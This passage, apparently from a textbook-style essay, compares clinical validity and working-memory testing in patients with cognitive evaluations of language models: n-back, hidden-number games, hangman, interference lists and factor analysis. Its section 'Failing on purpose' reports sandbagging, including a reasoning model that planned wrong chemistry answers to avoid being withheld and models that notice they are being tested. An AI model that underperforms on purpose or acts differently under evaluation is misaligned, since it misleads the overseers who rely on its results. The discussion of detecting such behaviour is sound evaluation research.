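Very low scores are more informative. Someone who guesses every time will get 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50}/2$, or about 3.5, and will score below 18 less than 2% of the time. *Towards Solving the Riddle of Forgetting in Functional Amnesia* reports that a patient, Mrs X, scored 26, 15 and 23 in three rounds. Guessing produces a score of 15 or lower about once in 300 rounds. A person who scores that low has usually recognised some of the right drawings and chosen the wrong ones instead.

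Clinicians can also take a validity score from a test they are already giving. Reliable Digit Span adds the longest length at which the patient repeats both strings correctly to the longest at which she reverses both. If the accountant manages six digits forwards and three backwards, her score is 9. A common cut-off for failure is 7 or less. Honest and deliberately poor performers differ by about 1.3 standard deviations on this score, so if both groups follow a normal curve, a cut-off that passes 90% of honest people will catch only about half of the others.

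Reliable Digit Span takes no extra time, but a real working-memory deficit can also lower the score. *False-Positive Error Rates for Reliable Digit Span and Auditory Verbal Learning Test* reports that 60 of 178 research participants with early Alzheimer's disease (34%) failed at the cut-off of 7. A lower cut-off produces fewer false alarms but detects fewer invalid performances. *Performance validity in outpatients with multiple sclerosis and cognitive complaints* reports that, on another validity test scored out of 90, lowering the cut-off from 84 to 82 raised specificity from 90% to 95% but reduced sensitivity from 84% to 67%.

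What a failed test means also depends on how many patients underperform. Roor, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population*, pooled 47 studies of 6,484 patients and found that 16% failed a stand-alone validity test. The rate was 6% in Parkinson's disease, 17% after head injury and 33% among people whose seizures have a psychological origin. It fell to 10% in studies that excluded patients with something to gain from a poor result. If a share $b$ of patients underperform, the chance that a patient who fails the test is one of them is

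$$\frac{b \times \text{sensitivity}}{b \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-b)(1-\text{specificity})}$$

Roor and colleagues use a typical sensitivity of .69 and specificity of .90. For a patient with no incentive to fail, they set the base rate of invalid performance, $b$, at 10%. The probability that a failed test reflects invalid performance is then 43%, so the failure is more likely than not a false alarm. For a patient with a pending disability claim, they set $b$ at 16%, and the probability is 57%. They recommend giving several independent tests. If the first patient fails two, the probability rises to 84%.

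Even these estimates may be too high. Roor and colleagues treat the share of patients who failed a test as the share who underperformed. But a test with a specificity of .90 fails 10% of patients who are trying, so we would expect a 10% failure rate even if everyone tried. By the same arithmetic, a failure rate of 16% means that only about 10% of patients were underperforming.

The accountant passed. If 10% of patients like her underperform, passing one such test reduces the chance that she did to about 4%.

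### A memory limit of about three

A language model can score low because it misread the task, though not because it was tired or depressed. The possibility of misreading led to a dispute about one of the first claims that a model has a human-like working memory.

Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave n-back tasks to GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. They presented 50 sequences of 24 letters, one letter at a time, and the model had to answer "m" for a match and a dash otherwise. They scored it by detection sensitivity,

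$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. Random answers score 0. A model that catches 69% of the matches and wrongly answers "m" to 31% of the other letters scores about 1. Gong and colleagues defined a model's capacity as the $n$ at which $d'$ drops to around 1. GPT-3.5 did well on 1-back and fell to about 1 on 3-back, which is also where people's performance drops markedly. They concluded that it had a limit of about three items, "strikingly similar to that of humans", and suggested that the limit might come from the model's architecture.

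When Gong and colleagues added a few symbols such as # and % to each letter and told the model to ignore them, it was no longer reliably above the threshold even on 1-back. The same happened on 2-back when they told it after each answer whether it had been right. They point out that distractions reduce people's working memory too, but a limit that depends this much on punctuation and feedback is hard to attribute to architecture. GPT-4 stayed well above the threshold at all three levels, and the cost kept them from testing it on harder ones.

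Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, tested whether the models had understood the task. They reused the letter sequences but asked the model to name the current letter and the letter $n$ places back, and to say whether they were identical, so a wrong answer showed which letter it had used. Each test began with a worked example of 24 letters. The eight models fell into three tiers by how often they named the right letter.

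| Tier | Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | Qwen 1.5 14B | 1.00 | .09 | .08 |
| Bottom | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | .14 | .17 |
| Bottom | Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 | .15 | .20 |
| Bottom | Qwen 1.5 32B | 1.00 | .14 | .22 |
| Middle | Gemma 2 27B | 1.00 | .57 | .36 |
| Middle | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.00 | .51 | .43 |
| Top | Qwen 2 72B | 1.00 | .81 | .84 |
| Top | Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | .99 | .93 |

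Hu and Lewis then checked whether the behaviour of one model from each tier fitted a different task, which they call m-back. They gave each model 2-back instructions and measured the probability it then assigned to three sets of answers, which were correct for 1-back, 2-back and 3-back respectively. Qwen 14B assigned the highest probability to the 1-back answers, even after the worked example. Gemma 27B did the same from the instructions alone, but favoured the 2-back answers once it had the example. Llama 70B favoured the 2-back answers from the instructions alone. The results for 3-back were similar. As Hu and Lewis note, we would conclude that a person who made such systematic errors had misunderstood the task.

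Next, Hu and Lewis let the models generate their own answers and tracked the errors letter by letter. Qwen gave 1-back answers throughout. Gemma began with mostly correct 2-back answers, but its 1-back answers became more common about halfway through the sequence. On the 3-back task, it soon drifted to 2-back answers. To test whether earlier errors caused the drift, Hu and Lewis inserted 1-back answers at the start of the conversation as if Gemma had given them. The more they inserted, the more often Gemma continued to give 1-back answers, despite the instructions and the example. Correct answers had a weaker influence on later ones.

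Hu and Lewis also tried practice trials like those given to human participants. The model worked through sequences of four letters, with a correction after each mistake, and had to get two in a row right within ten attempts before the real test. Qwen failed on both 2-back and 3-back. By the end it was copying the form of the corrections while making the same mistake. For the sequence s, j, s, g, it wrote that the letter two steps before g was s. After practice, Gemma did slightly better on 2-back (.61) and slightly worse on 3-back (.31). Llama, the best of the eight models, stayed at .99 on 2-back but fell from .93 to .62 on 3-back, although it had the same number of letters to keep track of as before.

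With the original worked examples, Llama could do much harder versions. On 8-, 9- and 10-back it correctly classified 83%, 78% and 72% of the letters as identical or different. When it first saw worked examples of every easier level, the figures rose to 90%, 90% and 85%. These scores overstate its performance, because two thirds of the letters are not matches and a model that always answered "different" would score 67%. The share of letters that Llama named correctly is more informative. It was 75%, 66% and 57% with the original examples, and 80%, 80% and 72% with the graded ones. Guessing among 20 letters would give 5%.

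Even those figures may overstate how well Llama did, because they appear to include the first ten of the 24 letters in a 10-back sequence, for which the right answer is "none". If Llama got all of those right, it named 26% of the remaining letters correctly without graded examples and 51% with them, which is still far above chance.

These results rule out a limit of three for language models in general. The bottom-tier models never did the 2-back task, so their scores don't show how much they can hold. The results are less conclusive for GPT-3.5, because Hu and Lewis blame misunderstanding and drift only "at least in part", and their detailed results for the middle tier come from Gemma, not GPT-3.5. Llama's accuracy also declined as $n$ rose, so some part of the task does get harder, whether that is holding the letters, counting back or telling similar positions apart.

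Drift is also a weakness in its own right, and it resembles the goal neglect of Duncan's head-injured patients. An evaluator should report it, but not as a memory limit of three items.

When Hu and Lewis had the models write out all the recent letters before each answer, even the bottom tier improved a lot. This result is hard to interpret because the new format may have made the task clearer, or it may have removed the need to hold the letters in memory.

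### Demands that come with the test

Psychologists who study children have long had the same difficulty. A child may fail a test because of "auxiliary task demands", challenges unrelated to the ability being measured, such as understanding the question or holding back a response.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 models on the same abilities in a more and a less demanding way. One grammar item paired "Rachelle had bought that chair" with "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the demanding version, they asked the model which sentence was more grammatical. In the other version, they asked nothing and checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. For reasoning problems, the demanding version required the model to produce an answer, and the other compared the probabilities of a few fixed options. Where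 answers were simply right or wrong, they measured the gap between the two versions as

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{low}}}{1-p_{\text{low}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{high}}}{1-p_{\text{high}}}$$

where $p_{\text{low}}$ and $p_{\text{high}}$ are the shares of correct answers under low and high demands.

Models generally scored higher on the less demanding versions of a test, and the difference between versions tended to be larger for small models. This relationship with size was significant for analogies, grammar and predicting the last word of a passage, but not for trick questions. Hu and Frank found the same pattern when they tested one model at ten points during its training, with the less demanding versions revealing its abilities earlier. An evaluator who compares a small model with a large one on a demanding test may therefore overestimate how much they differ in the ability itself.

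Reducing the demands can also make a model look better than it is. In one of the trick questions, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. When a version of such questions offered only the right answer and the tempting one, small models slightly preferred the right answer. But they had a much stronger preference for other, odd answers that this version left out.

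The wording and layout of a prompt also affect scores. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested six models on 30 versions of each test, combining three phrasings of the instructions with ten layouts that differed in punctuation, spacing and capital letters. Averaging over the versions reduces the effect of any single badly suited prompt, but it doesn't correct for a problem that all 30 share.

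In de Langis and colleagues' flanker task, models had to respond to the middle letter of a string such as BBCBB and ignore the rest. They were almost perfect when the outer letters called for the same response as the middle one, but got about 40–60% right when the outer letters called for the other response, compared with 93–96% for people. Weak inhibition could explain this, but de Langis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have had trouble with the idea of a centre. A model that always followed the outer letters would have scored close to zero, whereas guessing would produce a score near 50%. Confusion about the task therefore explains the result at least as well as weak inhibition does.

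In the same study, all the models became less accurate at card sorting as the 102-card conversation went on. This would suggest tiredness in a patient, but a more likely cause in a model is that the conversation fills up with the model's own wrong answers, as in Gemma's drift. An evaluator can check this by starting a new conversation halfway through.

Some test batteries now include safeguards against these problems. Haznitrama and colleagues separate failures to read the test material from cognitive errors, and Hou and colleagues interpret a model's scores only if it reaches a minimum level of performance.

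### Failing on purpose

Models can also underperform deliberately, which AI researchers call sandbagging. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI for safety, reported on a reasoning model that came across a document saying models with high chemistry scores would not be released. In its written reasoning, the model planned to get some of the questions wrong. AI companies' safety reports from 2025 and 2026 also describe models remarking in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use, even if it isn't trying to fail the test.

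People sometimes recognise validity tests too. In *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering*, 16 of 20 volunteers instructed to fake a memory problem failed the TOMM. Eight of the 20 said afterwards that they had suspected it was a test for faking. Only four volunteers passed, so at least four of those eight still failed.

An equivalent of the TOMM would probably work less well on models. The TOMM catches people faking memory problems because they underestimate how well real patients score on it, but a large model's training data probably included descriptions of the test. A model that deliberately underperforms only on chemistry would also probably pass an easy memory test. And since nobody knows how many models deliberately underperform, an evaluator has no value of $b$ to use when interpreting a failure.

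The reasoning about scores below chance also applies to language models, and it is more powerful with more questions. On 5,000 independent two-choice questions, a score below about 48.6% would be significantly worse than guessing, compared with 34% or less on the TOMM. But a model that swapped the two answer labels would also score below chance, and this method would not detect a model that aimed for 60%.

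Extra training can help check whether a model is deliberately underperforming, a method with no clinical equivalent. In 2025, one team at Britain's AI Security Institute trained some models to underperform, and a second team couldn't reliably identify them from their behaviour. A little extra training on correct answers restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that hadn't been trained to underperform, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was deliberately underperforming.

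### Repeated testing and hidden confusion

An evaluator can run a test on a frozen model thousands of times because the model starts each conversation afresh. A patient who retakes a test remembers some of it and gets tired, so a clinician may have only one or two chances to find out why the patient did badly. Repeating the same prompt won't show whether the model misunderstood it, but the evaluator can change only the instructions, the example or the answer format, and see which change restores the score.

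A clinician also learns a lot by watching the patient, who may hesitate, frown or ask what to do if she is confused. Qwen's answers were fluent and in the right format throughout, and Hu and Lewis note that models are often less likely than people to express uncertainty. The evaluator therefore has to design the test so that the answers reveal any misunderstanding, as Hu and Lewis did by making the models name the letter they were using.

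Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it is confused about the task, but these signs are hard to interpret. Hu and Lewis measured how much attention the models paid to the correct earlier letter. The highest figure for any part of the network was 72% in Qwen 2 72B, one of the two top-tier models, and 39% in the bottom-tier Qwen 14B. This difference suggests concentrated attention is a sign of doing the right task, but in Llama 70B, which did the task best, the highest figure was under 9%.

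## What memory tests measure when the model can reread everything

Even a model that understands the task and isn't failing on purpose takes a different memory test from the accountant. When the clinician reads out 5-1-8-3, the accountant has to keep the digits in mind because the sound is soon gone. When an evaluator types the same digits into a chatbot, they stay in the context window until the model has answered, much as if the clinician had printed them on a card and left it on the table.

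An accountant reading digits from a card could still misread one or reverse them incorrectly, but nobody would call that forgetting. A language model can also reread the digits, so it has to find them rather than keep them in memory. Its attention can confuse similar entries, so four digits should be easy to find in an otherwise empty conversation but may be hard to find after fifty similar strings.

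Researchers have dealt with this mismatch in two ways. Some also show human participants the full record, so that people and models take the same test. Others keep the crucial information out of the text, so that the model would have to hold it in memory as a person does.

### Three candidates for a model's working memory

At least two things in a language model could count as its working memory. One is the visible context, meaning the conversation so far. It is large and exact, but the user can read it too, so it resembles a shared sheet of paper. The other is the reasoning that a reasoning model writes out, which the user often can't see and the software may later delete.

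The remaining candidate is the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to each token. These can contain much more information than the token does. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that the final list of numbers may represent several plausible next steps, but the usual procedure reduces it to one token. An experimental method called Coconut skips that reduction and feeds the list back into the network as its next input.

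In an ordinary model, the activations depend entirely on the text. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) explains that they therefore can't hold a choice that varies between conversations with identical text. Suppose a user asks a model to choose a secret number and the model replies "DONE". Every conversation with exactly those words leaves the model in the same state, so if it later names 7 in one conversation and 4 in another, the difference must have arisen after that reply. Activations can still hold the result of a calculation that the model hasn't written down.

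The three candidates for a model's working memory can also diverge. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) cites research suggesting that information about the answer inside a model need not develop in step with its written reasoning. A claim about a model's working memory therefore has to specify which of the three it concerns.

### Showing people the history

Haznitrama and colleagues took the first approach in their test battery, NeuroCognition. They gave 10 models and 11 young adults a spatial working-memory test and a version of card sorting. (The battery also includes a test of abstract reasoning.) The models always had the full history of earlier moves, while the people did each test both with and without it.

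In the spatial test, a token is hidden in one of several boxes, and the player opens one box at a time. Once she finds the token, another appears in a box that hasn't held one yet, until every box has had its turn. The easy version has 8 boxes and allows 64 guesses. The hard version has 12 boxes, two kinds of token and 144 guesses. The score is

$$S = \frac{T_f}{T}\left(1 - \frac{n_{\text{err}}}{n_{\text{valid}}}\right)$$

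where $T_f$ is the number of tokens found out of $T$, $n_{\text{valid}}$ is the number of readable guesses, and $n_{\text{err}}$ is the number of avoidable errors. An error is avoidable if the player opens a box that can no longer contain a token, reopens one she has just found empty, or names a box that doesn't exist. Someone who finds all eight tokens in 25 guesses, two of them avoidable errors, scores 1 × (1 − 2/25), or .92.

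People averaged .900 without the history and .981 with it, so the history eliminated about four fifths of their losses. They all said their main problem had been forgetting which boxes they had opened. For them, the original test mostly measured memory maintenance.

Nine of the ten models scored a perfect 1.000 on the easy version when it was presented as text. Several failed almost completely when they had to work from images, even though the history was in front of them. These are the results for the hard version, with six of the ten models:

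| Player | Text | Image | Image and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| People shown the history | .970 | .957 | .976 |
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | .631 | .989 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.000 | .793 | .963 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .980 | .622 | .480 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .866 | .005 | .265 |
| Grok 4 Fast | .994 | .005 | .002 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | .760 | .135 | .016 |

GPT-5's score rose from .631 to .989 when text accompanied the images, although the text added nothing about the state of the game. Haznitrama and colleagues cite this improvement to support their conclusion that models struggle to manipulate information, whereas people struggle to maintain it. But with the text, GPT-5 no longer had to read the result of each move off a picture, and it made almost no errors. Its difficulty was therefore probably more with reading the images than with manipulating information.

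The weaker models' errors also suggest a problem with the images. On the hard image version, Claude Sonnet 4 again mostly named boxes that didn't exist (about 83 of its 144 guesses), and another 44 guesses had no readable answer. It scored .710 on hard card sorting from images, so it could read some pictures well enough. In card sorting, the model picks a card from 1 to 4, but in the image version of the box test, it must give a box's grid coordinates. Grok 4 Fast scored .994 when it could name boxes by number and close to zero whenever it had to locate them in a grid.

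The text version is a fairer test of manipulation, because no model named a nonexistent box in it. On the hard level, five of the ten models did better than people who could see the history, and five did worse, with scores as low as .536. Qwen3-VL guessed about 19 times per game at boxes that could no longer hold a token, which it could have worked out from the history. Some models therefore have trouble manipulating information they can reread, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made no avoidable errors. Each model played only three games per condition, so smaller differences, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop from .622 to .480 when text was added, may be due to chance.

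In card sorting, showing the history helps less, because the rule is never written there and the player still has to infer it. Five correct cards in a row complete a rule. If it takes the player $g_i$ cards to complete rule $i$, and she completes $n_c$ of the $N$ rules, her score is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c}\frac{5}{g_i}$$

A player who finds the new rule after one wrong card scores 5/6, or .83, for that rule, so an average of about .8 is close to the practical maximum. People scored .782 without the history and .838 with it. Seven of the ten models scored at least .75 on both text versions.

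The others did much worse. On the easy text version, when Qwen3-VL could choose a rule that feedback had already eliminated, it did so 73% of the time. A clinician would call this perseveration in a patient. GLM-4.5V scored .773 on the easy text version but .309 on the hard one, which added the card's background colour as a fourth possible rule. These failures had nothing to do with images, and the models had a complete record of the feedback.

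### A number that nobody wrote down

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* that tests such as n-back measure how a model uses its context window, because the model can look back at the earlier items. They instead designed tests in which the crucial information never appears in the text.

In the simplest one, the user asks the model to think of a whole number from 1 to $n$ without revealing it. A fixed reply confirms that the model has chosen. The user then asks whether the number is, say, 4. Huang and colleagues asked about each possible number in 200 separate conversations. If the model really holds a number $x$, chose it before the question and answers honestly, it says yes to the number $i$ only when $x = i$. The probability of a yes to $i$ is then the probability that it chose $i$, and since it must have chosen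 exactly one number,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{yes} \mid i) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(x = i) = 1$$

For example, someone who picks 7 in 60% of games and 3 in the rest will say yes 60% of the time when asked about 7, 40% of the time when asked about 3, and never when asked about any other number. These rates add up to 1, however lopsided her preferences are.

With ten numbers, 11 of the 17 models had totals below .05. Seven of those never answered yes for any number from 1 to 10, which is inconsistent with having chosen one of them. The totals for o3-mini (.205), Llama 3.1 70B (.465) and DeepSeek-R1 (.640) also fell well short of 1, while those for Llama 3.1 8B (.980), the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (1.085) and Llama 3.1 405B (1.195) were close to 1.

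GPT-4o's totals for other ranges show that its apparent pass was a coincidence. Sampling error alone could shift the total by about .06, which made the result look more like a pass.

| Largest number allowed | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's total | 0 | 2.18 | 1.60 | .92 | 2.03 | 1.09 | .08 | 0 | .005 |

Someone with a number in mind would say yes to exactly one option every time. When GPT-4o had three numbers to choose from, it said yes to more than two on average.

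Yes rates that total exactly 1 at every range wouldn't prove that the model held a number. A model that ignored the question and said yes at random a tenth of the time would also total 1 over ten numbers. GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 60.5% of conversations, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. Shkolnikov's argument implies that it can't have been holding 7 in some conversations and 6 in others, because the text was identical until the question arrived. A model could hold a number in this test only if it was the same number every time, and to that extent the set-up guarantees the failure.

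In a second test, Huang and colleagues asked each model to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects. A model contradicts itself if, for example, it answers that its object is heavier than an elephant and later that it is lighter than a cat. GPT-4o-mini gave contradictory answers in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average, and GPT-4o did in 173, after an average of 75.

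Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of a stable hidden object, but their control experiment suggests otherwise. When they told GPT-4o at every step what the object was and gave it the correct rankings of all the objects, it still contradicted itself in 145 of the 200 games. With so many questions, even a tiny error rate could produce this many failures. If errors were independent and each led to a contradiction, an error rate of about 0.8% per question would explain the original result, and about 0.5% would explain the control result. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from occasional wrong comparisons, which can happen even when the model is told what the object is.

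### When software deletes the reasoning

A reasoning model could avoid the problem by writing "I choose 7" in its private reasoning and looking it up later. It couldn't do this in the number test, because the reply confirming the choice was fixed in advance. In everyday use, it may lose the note because standard chat software discards the reasoning after each turn. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) describe this in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* and document the resulting failures in late-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

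The game of hangman, in which a player guesses the letters of a hidden word, illustrates their argument that such a system can't keep a secret. Suppose the letters revealed so far fit both "jazz" and "buzz", and the player guesses A. The correct response is yes if the word is "jazz" and no if it is "buzz". A model that sees only the public conversation has the same probability of saying yes in both cases, so it can't be reliably right in both. It could stay consistent by using the same word in every game, but then it wouldn't be choosing a word.

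Baldelli and colleagues tested this with four open models. After four turns of hangman, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one they asked the model to reveal its word, and in the others they asked about five candidates that fitted the letters so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and no other.

| What the model could see | Games passed, range over four models |
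|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2–12% |
| All its earlier reasoning as well | 82–98% |
| A short private note, rewritten each turn | 76–100% |

With the same weights, the models went from almost total failure to near-perfect consistency when the software let them keep some text. An evaluator who tested only the ordinary chat version might report a severe working-memory deficit in the model, when the cause was a decision about what text to delete. But keeping the reasoning wasn't always enough. In a second game, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness, Qwen3 32B passed only 16% of the time even with its earlier reasoning available.

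Written reasoning can also make a model appear to have held something in mind when it didn't. Huang and colleagues used a magic trick in which the player thinks of four numbers and follows instructions to copy, move and discard them. The last number left always matches one set aside earlier. Without written reasoning, models named matching numbers in 0–26% of trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, succeeded in all 150, and o3-mini in 145. But the trick works with any four numbers, so a model can pick them after the final question and work through the steps in writing, without having had any numbers in mind while it received the instructions.

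### Old values competing with new ones

Unlike in hidden-number games, the information a model needs is usually in the text, along with many similar entries. A patient's record, for example, may contain dozens of blood-pressure readings, of which only the last is current. When old information makes it harder for people to remember new information, psychologists call it proactive interference, and they call the reverse retroactive interference.

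Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested proactive interference in models with between 0.6 billion and more than 600 billion weights. They listed values for 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: plunger", in mixed order. Each category received between 3 and 400 values, and the model had to report the latest one. A person with the list on paper could do this by searching upwards from the bottom, though it would be tedious.

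Each doubling of the number of values lowered the models' accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. When there were few values, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the correct one. As the number grew, the models returned much earlier values, and eventually some that had never been in the list.

Models generally do worse on longer text, so Wang and Sun also kept the list the same and changed only how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when asked about two categories but scored below 5% when asked about all 46, so length alone can't explain the failure.

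Telling the models to forget earlier values barely helped. They often returned values from just before the instruction, as if it had drawn attention to them. It worked much better to insert a fake exchange in the middle of the list, in which a user asked for the current values and an assistant supplied them. With this interruption, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 values per category as it normally did with 30 to 45. Written reasoning generally didn't help, and with longer lists the reasoning models reached their output limits.

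Wang and Sun see this resistance to interference as a measure of working-memory capacity, as it is in people. They contrast the models' steady decline with human performance, which levels off as old information accumulates. But they take the human result from earlier studies, in which people had to rely on memory. A person who reports an old value under those conditions has lost track of the current one, but a model can still read the whole list, so its error is a failure to pick out the current value.

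### Do the two kinds of interference dissociate?

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models the same kind of list but asked either for the latest value in each category or for the first. With three values per category, the models averaged about 94% on both questions. With 300, they got 25% of the first values right and 3% of the latest.

To summarise each model's results, Chattaraj and Raj measured the area under its accuracy curve:

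$$\text{score} = \int_{N=3}^{300} A(N)\, d\log_{10}(N+1)$$

where $A(N)$ is the percentage correct with $N$ values per category. Perfect accuracy throughout gives 100 × (log₁₀ 301 − log₁₀ 4), or about 188.

| Model | First value (new competitors) | Latest value (old competitors) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| o4-mini | 170.5 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 178.4 | 170.3 |
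| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 139.8 | 126.4 |
| Average of all 39 | 155 | 85 |

All 39 models did better on the first value. Across models, the two scores correlated at only .21, with a plausible range of −.11 to .49. Model size explained about half of the variation in the first score but only 6% in the second. Chattaraj and Raj conclude that the models probably use two distinct processes, one that preserves early information and one that selects recent information. The checklist for dissociations gives several reasons to be cautious about this conclusion.

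The two tasks didn't separate models equally well. Average accuracy on the first value stayed around 95% up to 50 values per category. That range covers 59% of the scale used to calculate the score, so the models had little room to differ over most of the scale. A ceiling like this weakens the score's correlation with any other score, whether or not the two depend on the same process.

o1 has the most striking profile, ranking first on one score and 35th on the other. Its score for the latest value is about 1.7 standard deviations below the average of the other 38 models, and by Crawford and Howell's formula about 5% of comparable models would score lower. The gap between its two standardised scores is more unusual, and roughly 1% of comparable models would show one as large. But o1 stood out only after Chattaraj and Raj had tested 39 models, and the chance that at least one of them would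 show such a gap is about 30%. o4-mini has a similar profile, which makes luck less likely, although the same company built both models.

Different amounts of a single capacity can't explain all the results. Compared with Claude 3.5 Haiku, o1 scored 47 points higher on first values and 104 points lower on latest values, which is the kind of crossover that Shallice required. But one process might help with one task and interfere with the other, as reading does in the Stroop test. A strong bias towards early entries would make a model good at finding first values and bad at finding latest ones. Alone, this bias would make the correlation between the two scores negative. Combined with a general skill that raised both scores, it could produce a correlation near zero or slightly above it, without separate processes for preserving and selecting information.

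The errors don't settle the matter either, because the same two types were common on both tasks. Chattaraj and Raj describe failures on the first value as passive, because the model often returns nothing, and failures on the latest value as active, because it returns a competing value. But when models failed on the first value, they returned nothing in 50.8% of cases and another value from the right category in 46.0%. When they failed on the latest value, the figures were 42.5% and 56.1%.

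Some of the published scores also need checking. GPT-5 has the same first-value score as o1, although its accuracy with 300 values was 38% and o1's was 100%. By the formula, that drop should have lowered GPT-5's score by about five points. Chattaraj and Raj say that their results come from one kind of task and that they can't rule out a single mechanism. There is good evidence that models report the latest of many values less reliably than the first, and that this gap is much larger in some models than in others, but there is weaker evidence for two separate kinds of memory.

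### Found but misread

A model could return an old value because its attention went to the wrong entry, or because it found the right entry but other entries corrupted the answer. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in 15 older open models with up to 14 billion weights. Gong used the n-back task and supplied the correct answers to earlier items so that a model's own mistakes couldn't mislead it.

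Gong first identified the parts of each network that mattered most for the task, then measured where they attended. When the models missed a true match, those parts had usually attended to the right letter, so the information needed for a correct answer was available. Their attention was mainly elsewhere in only 16% of misses on 2-back and 7% on 3-back.

False alarms were different because when a matching letter appeared one position too early or too late, the model usually attended to it and had to recognise that it was in the wrong place. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations could tell these near misses from true matches almost perfectly, while the model's own answers did so only slightly better than chance. Activations can therefore contain information that a model fails to use in its answer.

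Gong then sharpened the attention of the networks' most important parts, which raised sensitivity, $d'$, by only about .05. Partly erasing the identity of every letter except the right one raised it by .60 and helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and difficulty. Erasing the same amount of random information made almost no difference. In these models, the main problem was that other letters interfered after the model had found the right one.

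This explanation may not apply to lists of changing values or to much larger models. But it does show that rereading involves at least two steps, finding an item and using it, and that an error alone doesn't reveal which step failed.

None of these studies tested models released since mid-2026, and newer models may resist interference better. *TriggerBench* (June 2026) reported that leading models answered about 98% of direct questions about earlier parts of a conversation correctly, even with 100,000 tokens of text. They did clearly worse when they had to act on earlier information in the same conversations without a reminder. For example, a user might mention a nut allergy and, much later, ask for a cake recipe. The model then has to connect the recipe to the allergy without the cue that a direct question about allergies would provide.

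## Whether model scores divide into human abilities

Digit span, n-back and the box search all count as tests of working memory. An evaluator who reports a "working-memory deficit" from a low score on one of them is predicting low scores on the others too. That prediction is reasonable only if scores on working-memory tests correlate in the population tested. The evidence that they do comes from people, and the correlation may not hold for language models.

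### Which tests should agree

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses mathematics benchmarks to explain what an ability label requires. Models that do well on one mathematics benchmark should tend to do well on another (convergent validity). Scores on the two benchmarks should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a history quiz (discriminant validity). If every benchmark correlated equally with every other, a low mathematics score would suggest a generally weak model rather than a specific weakness in mathematics.

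Human scores meet both requirements, though only modestly. Nearly all cognitive tests correlate positively in people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in a set of tests, and that general factors from independently built sets correlate above .95. The remaining variance leaves room for narrower abilities, such as the executive functions that Miyake and colleagues separated. In a sample of 345 people that Hou and colleagues analysed, digit span and n-back correlated at .32. On average, pairs of tasks meant to measure the same ability correlated .16 higher than pairs meant to measure different ones.

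### Factor analysis step by step

Factor analysis looks for groups of tests on which scores rise and fall together. The researcher starts with a table that has a row for each test-taker and a column for each test, then calculates the correlation between every pair of tests. In this invented example, the two memory tests go together, and so do the two knowledge tests:

| | Digit span | Operation span | Vocabulary | General knowledge |
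|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit span | 1 | .5 | .2 | .2 |
| Operation span | .5 | 1 | .2 | .2 |
| Vocabulary | .2 | .2 | 1 | .5 |
| General knowledge | .2 | .2 | .5 | 1 |

The researcher then looks for a few dimensions that can stand in for the four tests. The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, the second captures the most of what remains, and so on. Here the first accounts for 47.5% of the variance and weights all four tests equally, so it reflects general ability. The second accounts for 27.5% and separates people who are better at the memory tests from people who are better at the knowledge tests. (Factor analysis proper also sets aside part of each score as error or as specific to one test.)

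Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many dimensions to keep. They shuffle the scores within each column, which destroys any real relationship between tests, and keep only the dimensions that are larger than those in the shuffled data. They then usually rotate the dimensions to line up with clusters of tests, and name each one after the tests that depend on it most.

If all four tests correlated at .8, the first component would account for 85% of the variance and no clusters would appear. For $p$ tests that all correlate at $r$, its share is

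$$\frac{1 + (p-1)r}{p}$$

Factor analysis works only on differences between test-takers. If every model copies 50 digits perfectly, copying scores won't correlate with any other scores, and the analysis will miss an ability that all the models have. A factor is a summary of the scores and may not correspond to a single cause. Krakauer describes an old alternative from the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, in which each test draws on many small processes and tests correlate because they share some of these processes.

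### Long spans and poor card sorting

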